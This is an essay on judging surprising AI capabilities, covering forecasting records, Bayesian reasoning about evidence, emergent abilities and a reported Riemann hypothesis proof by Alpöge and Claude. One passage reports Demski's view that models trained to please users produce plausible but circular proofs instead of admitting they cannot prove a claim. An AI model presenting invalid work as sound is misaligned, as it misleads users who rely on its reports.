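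People who know how easy it is to read too much understanding into a computer's output can still underestimate what computers will be able to do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote about the first mistake, known as the ELIZA effect, in the 1990s, with the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" but isn't grateful. He also thought anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. In 2023 he said that the progress of AI had caught him completely off guard. It's hard to dismiss him as gullible, but his astonishment partly reflects how low his expectations had been.

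### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied a more everyday kind of expectation, which is what else people think a model can do after they see it answer one question.

They begin with two imaginary models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly and can't do anything else. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may well trust it with all of mathematics. If this user asks equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while someone who trusts the first model only with arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

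To see how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey. For each pair of questions, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one of them correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered the other question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logical reasoning.

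A pilot showed that most random pairs of questions didn't change people's beliefs. For example, if a model correctly answers a question about a sitcom, people don't conclude anything about its arithmetic. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and mostly used those. They collected 18,972 examples. BERT's predictions suggest that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (an average probability of 0.46 versus 0.32).

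The researchers then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight real models. Let $b$ be the estimated belief that a model will answer a question correctly, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

This scoring rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much the doubt counts. A value of $\alpha = 1$ represents a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, while $\alpha = 99$ represents one who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers divided each total by the highest possible total to give a final score between 0 and 1.

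GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for the relaxed user, 0.569, but the worst for the cautious one, 0.379. Alpaca, a far weaker model, had the best score for the cautious user, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

I think this overstates the result. With $\alpha$ at 99, the score is close to the average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so the gap means people would be only a point or two more confident in GPT-4 than in Alpaca on the questions each got wrong. Dividing by the highest possible total also means a model gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates, based on people who had seen only one answer from an unnamed model. The safer conclusion is that people were no better at guessing where GPT-4 would fail than where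 Alpaca would, which is still a problem if they trust GPT-4 with more important work.

The individual cases are more persuasive. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, which made participants more confident that it could identify which of two actions was clearly wrong: stabbing someone in the heart, or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school. The model got that question wrong. A person who got the first question right and the second wrong would be very strange, so it's understandable that participants didn't expect it.

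### Why fluent answers mislead

Benson-Tilsen calls this a broken inference. His example is category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. If someone talks sensibly about it, we infer that they have something like "intuitive physics" for the objects it describes, so they could recognise the same structure in a new setting or work out what would change if we dropped one of its conditions. This inference is usually right for people, because it's hard to learn to say the right things without developing that intuition.

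He argues that the bet fails for language models because developers train them mostly on the short, checkable tasks that we would also use to test for understanding. Similarly, if driving examiners always used one route through town, the test would work well for people who had learned to drive in the usual way, but not for somebody who had driven only that route, ten thousand times.

Demski describes a similar experience of his own in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In long conversations, a model explained category theory as well as a textbook, then made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, he typically got plausible but circular arguments.

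But Demski doubted that these failures were fundamental. He suspected that the bad proofs came mainly from training models to satisfy the user's request, which discourages them from admitting when they can't. He also disputed that such systems inevitably need far more data than people do. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from, and some of these models have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

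The complaint about proofs is now out of date. The leading systems produce new proofs that pass Lean's check, which rejects any proof that assumes its own conclusion. When one of these systems talks well about mathematics, it is now much safer to infer that it can prove something new.

Inferring other abilities from mathematical ability is still risky, even for people who know the system well. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because it expected of the model what we would all expect of a person, that anyone who can settle a famous conjecture can work out the rules of a simple game. Much of the trouble lay in the software around the model, so the expectation may not have been so wrong about the model itself, but its developers hadn't foreseen the problem.

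Benson-Tilsen also thinks that familiarity affects how impressed we are. He finds image generators about as impressive as language models, but suspects that language models impress some people more because computers had been producing intricate pictures for years, but not intricate text.

### How well did the experts do?

Asking experts what they expect might avoid these problems. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and found them about right overall, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late.

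However, the errors varied by field. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that progress had been slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a panel can be right on average and still be wrong about most kinds of task.

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different researchers, the predictions were much less accurate. AI reached nine milestones, all earlier than predicted. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They expected AI to become good enough in 2027 to win the World Series of Poker, although a program had reached that standard in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, which the researchers had thought were four to ten years away.

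Alexander suspects that many respondents gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable. People who always answer "about six years" for a fairly hard task will look accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next. The evidence partly fits this. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Without new information, well-founded forecasts would have kept the same date, while forecasts made purely out of habit would have moved six years later.

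The answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, researchers' median estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. Their median estimate for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply was 2138. Grace regarded these as two ways of asking the same thing. If a slight rewording can move the answer by 77 years, the researchers can't have had a very definite expectation, and it's hard to say what would have surprised them.

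Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. They forecast what the best scores would be a year later on MATH, the set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The table shows their forecasts with some others.

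| Score or milestone | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | Superforecasters, 2021 | 57% | 68% |
| MATH, June 2022 | Superforecasters, 2021 | About 13% | 50% |
| Proving theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals | AI researchers, 2016 | 2066 | By 2026 |
| The same | AI researchers, 2022 | 2037 | By 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | AI Futures Project, 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

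The superforecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20% on MATH. Steinhardt's own forecast was lower than theirs, and he believed most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. The actual result badly surprised him, but his forecasts a year later were much better. Both new results fell near the middle of the range he gave, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

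Other forecasters were slower to adjust. In the second half of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, despite their general skill at forecasting.

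More recent forecasts have sometimes overestimated progress. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The best score was 72% when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted 85% by the middle of 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a wider survey of forecasts for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Cotra, who entered the same survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

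Experts also disagree, so there may be no single expert expectation for a result to exceed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040.

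Close observers and the public may be surprised by different events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question about when a fairly modest form of general AI will arrive. Alexander describes how the forecast date became much earlier around April 2022. Google had just published results for PaLM, a language model that used no important new ideas but showed that making models larger still improved them. ChatGPT, which astonished the press later that year, hardly changed the forecast. Anyone judging AI by people's surprise would have picked a different breakthrough depending on whom they asked.

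### Writing expectations down

The best response for defenders of unexpected competence is to say whose expectations they mean and to record those expectations before the result is known. We can then check the claim that "nobody expected this". A record also makes both of the mistakes described above harder, because it would show if a sceptic had dropped chess after calling it impressive, or if an enthusiast claimed to be amazed by something they had rated as likely.

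Daniel Litt, the mathematician whom Epoch AI interviewed about the unevenness of AI, has done this with money. As Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) relates, in March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1. If he puts the chance of losing at $p$, his expected gain for each unit that Besiroglu stakes is

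$$(1-p) - 3p = 1 - 4p$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 25%. So we know roughly how unlikely he thought it was. By February 2026 he expected to lose. This is much more informative than hearing that a well-known sceptic is impressed, because we know what he expected, how confident he was and how quickly he changed his mind. It doesn't remove the observer from the judgement, though, since Litt himself decides whether a paper is good enough.

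A forecast can also specify what would count as a disappointment. In an exchange in *10 year timelines remain unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3*, someone asks which impressive feats would make people think dangerous AGI was further away if AI hadn't achieved them within three to five years. One forecaster answers that they would expect AGI later if, by then, AI couldn't do 70% of the tasks that fairly good software engineers usually finish in eight hours without much background on the particular task. This commitment is useful because it names the tasks, the success rate and the deadline, and because both success and failure would be informative.

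Records like these can also help us decide which observers to listen to. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to identify the panel members who are most accurate on questions such as coding benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. In Proudfoot's terms, a suitable observer would be someone whose past expectations had been accurate. Choosing observers by their record seems better than choosing them by fame or job title, but accuracy on one subject may not extend to another. For example, the forecasters who were about right on benchmarks in 2025 were wrong about revenue.

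A tally of correct predictions isn't enough to identify the people whose expectations should count. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that is a good record depends on how bold the predictions were, because anyone can score well by predicting things that are nearly certain. Forecasters need to give probabilities and, preferably, have someone else grade their predictions.

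A more basic limit of recording forecasts is that people only forecast what they think to ask about. Grace's list had 32 milestones, and a system might do something remarkable that wasn't on that list or anyone else's. Defenders of unexpected competence care most about this kind of success. We could ask forecasters afterwards how likely they would have thought it, but then we would again be relying on their memory and honesty.

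Even a well-recorded surprise can have several causes. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. Cotra thought in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A forecaster who understood perfectly how a model's abilities grow with spending could still have underestimated the models of 2025 by expecting too little spending. Another could have underestimated them by thinking language models were a dead end. To tell these causes apart, we would need to know the forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers.

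## When a surprising success is evidence of general ability

A result is *diagnostic* if it is much more probable under one hypothesis about a system than under its rival. A forecaster who gave a result a 1% chance has good reason to be surprised when it happens, but the result doesn't help us tell whether the system has general ability if it was just as improbable for a system with that ability as for one without it.

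Take two hypotheses. Under $B$, the system has broad ability, which extends to kinds of task nobody prepared it for. Under $N$, it has only narrow skill at the kinds of task it practised. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of a result $E$, is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(N\mid E)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid N)}$$

The odds of $B$ against $N$ after the result are the odds before it multiplied by how many times more probable the result is under $B$ than under $N$. The overall probability of the result, which determines how surprised we should be, doesn't appear in the formula.

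### Four invented results

Suppose we start by giving $B$ a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The table uses invented probabilities to show how likely we should think $B$ is after each of four results.

| Result | Probability under B | Probability under N | Overall probability | Chance of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a test after training for it | 0.95 | 0.80 | 81.5% | 12% |
| Succeeds at a task without any training for it | 0.30 | 0.01 | 3.9% | 77% |
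| Produces a freak result | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Fails an easy task | 0.02 | 0.50 | 45.2% | 0.4% |

For the untrained success, the ratio is 0.30 to 0.01, or 30. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 30 gives 30 to 9, or a probability of 77%. For the freak result, suppose someone secretly picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and the system guesses it first time. This would be astonishing, but it shouldn't change anyone's mind about the system. The failure was nearly as likely as not, so it would surprise hardly anyone, but it almost rules out $B$.

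People who accept these numbers can still reach different conclusions. After the untrained success, a sceptic who started at 1% should be at about 23%, and an enthusiast who started at 50% should be at about 97%.

The numbers are also open to dispute. The 0.01 for the untrained success assumes that nobody prepared the system for the task, which outsiders can rarely check. Even a modest doubt about the training data makes the success much weaker evidence for $B$. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training did cover the task, in which case the probabilities from the first row apply. The result then has a probability of 0.365 under $B$ and 0.089 under $N$, and the chance of $B$ rises only to about 31%.

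The 0.02 in the last row assumes that a system with broad ability almost never fails at easy things. This is a fair assumption about people but may not be about machines. If a broadly able machine would fail such a task a quarter of the time, the failure lowers $B$ only to about 5%. When people argue about whether a silly mistake shows that a model can't really think, they are often disagreeing about how likely a broadly able model is to make one.

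### Risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper thought about a similar problem in Vienna in 1919. His lecture *Science* (1957) recounts how he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler at once explained it by feelings of inferiority, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

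Popper complained that Adler's theory could explain anything. Under the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child both act from feelings of inferiority, because each needs to prove to himself that he dares to do it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the Sun would seem slightly displaced during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition could have refuted the theory by finding no displacement. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only if they come from risky predictions, where we would have expected something else without the theory.

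People often argue about AI as Adler argued about his patients, fitting every result to their view without saying which result would change their mind. An enthusiast can attribute every success to intelligence and every failure to a bad prompt, while a sceptic can attribute the successes to the training data and the failures to a lack of understanding.

Popper later proposed a measure of how severe a test is, which Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, sets out. It compares the probability of the evidence $e$ given a hypothesis $h$ and our background knowledge $b$ with its probability given the background knowledge alone:

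$$\text{severity}=\frac{P(e\mid h,b)}{P(e\mid b)}$$

If we treat the 10% starting point as background knowledge, success on the task the system wasn't trained for scores 0.30/0.039, or about 7.7, as a test of $B$. Success on the task it was trained for scores about 1.2, and the freak result scores 1. Failure on the easy task scores only 1.1 as a test of $N$, because it was quite likely anyway. So a sceptic who predicts that a model will make a silly mistake takes little risk and deserves little credit for being right, even if the mistake counts strongly against the enthusiast's view.

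### Does it matter what the builder already knew?

Those who defend unexpected competence as evidence of general ability give extra weight to success at tasks an AI wasn't trained to do. Philosophers of science have long disputed a similar idea, that evidence supports a theory more strongly if nobody used it to build the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory can't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress the ignorant and that scientific thinkers shouldn't make much of them.

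John Maynard Keynes explained why prediction might seem more valuable than it is. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it. That reason supports the hypothesis, but we wrongly attribute the support to the hypothesis having come before the data.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows what prediction can add. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down predictions for all 100 flips before the first one, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person's prediction for the hundredth flip far more. The probability of guessing 99 flips correctly by luck is about 1 in $6\times10^{29}$, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

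On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak predictivism, successful prediction matters because it is a sign of something else that is good. This fits AI well, because we want to know whether a model has a method that will keep working. A model that solves new kinds of problem probably has one, while a model that has memorised a test's answers is like the person who recites the flips.

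Practised success still has value as evidence, as Colin Howson's urn example shows. If we draw a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and draw a black one 620 times, the draws support the hypothesis that about 62% of the tickets are black very well, even though we built the hypothesis from them. Similarly, a high score after much practice is good evidence of skill at the practised task. But it does little to help us decide between $B$ and $N$, because both hypotheses predict it.

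Some critics object that this approach makes a theory's merit depend on what its author had in mind. That objection is weaker for AI, because the relevant facts are the examples and rewards used in training, and these affect the system whatever its developers intended.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a different standard. In Rubin's summary, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it probably would not have passed, or passed so well, had it been false. In the invented cases, a narrow system would fail only 20% of the time on the test it had trained for, so passing that test is a poor reason to believe in broad ability. It would fail the untrained task 99% of the time, so that task is a much more severe test. The freak result is also improbable for a narrow system, but it doesn't count as a pass because it fits $B$ no better than $N$.

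Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, builds a test on this principle for programs that predict, for example, which applicants would do well on a course. Such a program may really be predicting an applicant's gender or race. The test compares the program's errors in predicting success with its errors in predicting gender or race, and is designed so that a program with this flaw is very unlikely to pass. In an admissions example, the program passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats the race result as inconclusive because a sound program can also fail. An evaluator of general ability could similarly work out how a narrow system would get a high score, then design a test on which that method would fail.

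Mayo's standard also accounts for how researchers obtained the evidence. If they try many analyses and report the one that worked, a false hypothesis is much more likely to pass. Popper's formula compares only the stated evidence with the stated hypothesis, so it gives the same result whether the evidence came from one attempt or from the best of a thousand.

### How selection spoils a surprise

Suppose somebody tries a thousand prompts on a narrow system, each with a 1% chance of a striking reply, and posts the best reply online. On average, luck alone will yield ten striking replies. The chance of getting at least one is

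$$1-0.99^{1000}\approx 99.996\%$$

A reader who thinks the post shows a single attempt will treat it as an untrained success and raise their estimate from 10% to 77%. If they know about the other 999 prompts, they should stay at 10%, because either kind of system would almost certainly have produced something worth posting.

The number of striking replies would have been very informative, because with the probabilities in the table, a broadly able system would give about 300 of them and a narrow one about ten. Testers can preserve this information by reporting every attempt, as OpenAI partly did in October when it gave the number of open problems its model had tried. They can also choose their prompts in advance, but Rubin warns that a published plan doesn't make it any clearer how severe a test was if researchers may depart from the plan. A tester who drops a prompt as badly worded only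 after seeing a dull reply is still selecting which results to count.

Selection also affects which tasks AI masters first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that the first impressive achievements will tend to be the ones whose difficulty we most overestimated. Suppose experts list twenty tasks and are 95% sure that each one requires general ability. If their confidence is well judged, about one of the twenty can be done without it. A narrow system can succeed only at that one, so the first success on the list is much weaker evidence of general ability than the 95% suggests.

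Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's victory at chess was little evidence of general ability, because its methods were of little use elsewhere. He gave more weight to AlphaGo, which seemed to him to apply fairly general techniques to one game. This judgement required knowing how the programs worked, because the victories alone don't show how general the methods were.

### Abilities defined by their unpredictability

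Language models seemed to make surprise easier to define precisely. Their average error in predicting text falls smoothly as they get larger, so developers can forecast it. But in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and much better beyond it. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

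Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about three times as many parameters.

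This definition improves on ordinary surprise because it specifies which method of prediction has to fail. But the same ability can still count as emergent at one time and not at another. Wei and colleagues reported that training models to follow instructions helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

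Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of the jumps. Suppose an answer has $L$ digits and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^L$. The table applies this formula to ten-digit answers from a series of steadily improving models.

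| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Progress looks steady if we count wrong digits, but if we give credit only for perfect answers, we see almost none for three models and then a leap. A small test makes the leap look even sharper, because the first model would probably get none of a hundred sums right and seem unable to add at all.

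Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the jumps in multiplication and addition became smooth curves. With the strict scoring but many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the cases others had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

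Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring could hide gradual gains, but they thought this did not fully explain the jumps in performance, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

### Where the dispute stands

*Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

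One reason is that the gentler scoring has its own faults. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000, which is too large an error for anyone who needs the sum.

Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models gave to the correct answers on two multiple-choice exams. Performance still stayed flat until a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then it rose.

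In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer luck in training as a third explanation. Training starts from random numbers, and researchers usually train only one large model of each size. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small language model in 80 different random ways and trained each version on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored near zero because they never learned to give a multiple-choice answer, and the rest scored at least as well as guessing. All the versions of a model three times larger did about as well as guessing or better.

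So when one model is trained at each size, the results may jump from failure to success even though the *chance* of success rises gradually. If that chance is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four sizes, a researcher may well see two failures, then two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a measure with partial credit, so strict scoring didn't cause the split.

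Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside small models during training. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. The others were bad at it for a long time and then suddenly became good, at a point that varied from run to run. They improved when parts of the model learned which parts of the earlier text to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the improvement immediately gave it most of the ability.

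This is good evidence that some abilities appear suddenly, but the ability here was repeating a list. A narrow skill can appear as suddenly as a general one, so an ability's sudden appearance is poor evidence that it is general.

Forecasting has also improved. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers compared training datasets using very small models. With measures that give partial credit, results on five benchmarks became over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the computing the full-sized models needed. An ability that was emergent in 2022 may no longer be emergent, simply because people have found a better way to predict it.

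*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that other researchers use "emergence" for any ability that nobody explicitly trained. That is closer to what defenders of unexpected competence want, though it doesn't depend on how hard the ability was to predict. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell set a stricter standard in the paper, requiring researchers to find a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour. Without such a mechanism, emergence is only what Berti and colleagues call "observer-side surprise".

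### The least impressive thing AI won't do soon

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by naming a diagnostic result before it happens. In 2017 Yudkowsky described a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One answer was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", a reader has to work out that "it" is the jug. At the time, the best programs scored between 50% and 60%. Within months a new one reached about 70%, which was much closer to the 80% threshold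 but didn't refute the prediction.

The question is about the *least* impressive thing because almost everyone agrees about the most impressive ones. In 2017 both optimists and pessimists would have said that AI wouldn't cure cancer by 2019, so that prediction couldn't have shown who understood AI better. In Popper's terms, a view that forbids more is riskier, and a person's view forbids the most when it rules out something that sounds easy.

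Yudkowsky added that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present, so anyone who named too easy a task had to worry that DeepMind would do it. Once such a prediction is public, developers can train for the task, and success then belongs in the first row of the table, where it hardly matters, instead of the second. One remedy is to name only the kind of task in advance and have someone else choose the examples after the developers have finished training.

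Benson-Tilsen avoided the difficulty by limiting the training data instead of naming a task. He doubted that AI would soon match modern language models after training on 1/300 as much human-written text. For a model trained on 15 trillion words, that would be 50 billion, still far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers can aim at this target without undermining the test, because reaching it honestly would mean they had found a much more efficient way for machines to learn.

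He had first guessed 1,000 or 10,000 times less data. He lowered the number because the question asks for the least impressive feat, and stopped where he was still fairly confident. A reduction of 20 times wouldn't have surprised him much, since much of the text models learn from is junk and training methods keep improving. Anyone answering the question faces the same trade-off, because a bolder answer is more informative but more likely to be wrong.

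The answer is hard to score. Someone could train a small model to imitate the internal workings of a large one and report that it had needed very little text. Benson-Tilsen would reject this, since one could also copy the large model and claim to have used no text at all, but he expects people would then accuse him of moving the goalposts. He also reserved the right to judge whether any particular experiment addressed his point, which is reasonable but makes the prediction less binding. His example of a model that has never read about angular momentum was also hard to score, because he hadn't specified what text to remove.

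He has also complained about the demand for exact predictions. People make sound judgements all the time without a scoring rule, such as when a court infers what a defendant intended, and he thinks he should be able to argue that AI doesn't understand things without first finding a task that no system can pass in an unforeseen way. He is right that a vague judgement can be correct, but we have no good way to find out when it is wrong.

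Even a clear success might be only weak evidence of general ability. Benson-Tilsen has said he would be very surprised by a system that performed like GPT-4 after learning from less than ten times as much text as a well-read adult has read. He would also be more worried, but he wouldn't necessarily conclude that AGI was about to arrive. He considers the result improbable but hasn't said how much more probable it would be if AGI were near. Forecasters who name a task could give the probability that a system with broad ability would succeed at it and the probability that a system with narrow skill would. Readers could then work out in advance how much a success should change their minds.

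## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a formal result that few expected

Long before 2026, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that only a very capable AI could solve, though few had said how much solving it should change anyone's mind. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon, and anyone with enough computing power can check it. So people who trust formal tasks and people who look for surprises had the same result to interpret.

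The zeta function extends the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ to complex numbers $s$. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only where the real part of $s$ is ½.

For prime numbers, this means that the standard estimate of how many there are up to $x$, written $\text{li}(x)$, is never far out. For every $x$ from 2,657 upwards, the true number $\pi(x)$ satisfies

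$$|\pi(x)-\text{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

The estimate for the number of primes up to a million is about 129 higher than the true count of 78,498, and the formula allows an error of about 550. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis, so the proof confirmed those too.

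### What Alpöge and Claude each did

In August Anthropic had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Scientific American reported that Claude quickly gave up and turned to a related question, on which it improved the known bound. In October an AI proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes. The proof showed that the real parts of the zeros are between 1/8 and 7/8, which puts the zeros at most 3/8 from the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them. Mathematicians had known only that the real parts were between 0 and 1.

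*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the first and last entries of the timeline in Alpöge's statement. The first is a determinant that OpenAI published on 6 October, and the last, dated 16 November, is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. On 20 October, Alpöge and Claude settled on the weighted sum over primes that the proof uses. The dated steps cover 41 days, though the two had been working together for months.

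The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, about counting the points on a curve in a finite number system. Suppose a polynomial of degree $d$, which isn't zero everywhere, vanishes $m$ times over at each of $N$ points. (For example, $x^3$ vanishes three times over at 0.) A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counted in this way, so

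$$mN \le d, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

With degree 1,000 and $m = 10$, there can be at most 100 points. A larger $m$ lowers the limit. But working out $m$ involves taking derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is Claude's suggestion that the chain should have about $\sqrt X$ links for a sum over numbers up to $X$, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge admits that he has yet to master large parts of the argument, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million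 Lines* (Maier, 2026).

Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the finished proof into three stages. The first and hardest puts an upper limit on the weighted sum over certain ranges. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would contradict that limit. The third rules out zeros to the left as well, because zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side.

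### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released 175,187 files of uncommented Lean code, about 17 million lines, instead of a conventional paper. He also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it exceeded 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He says its first theorem began by noting that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

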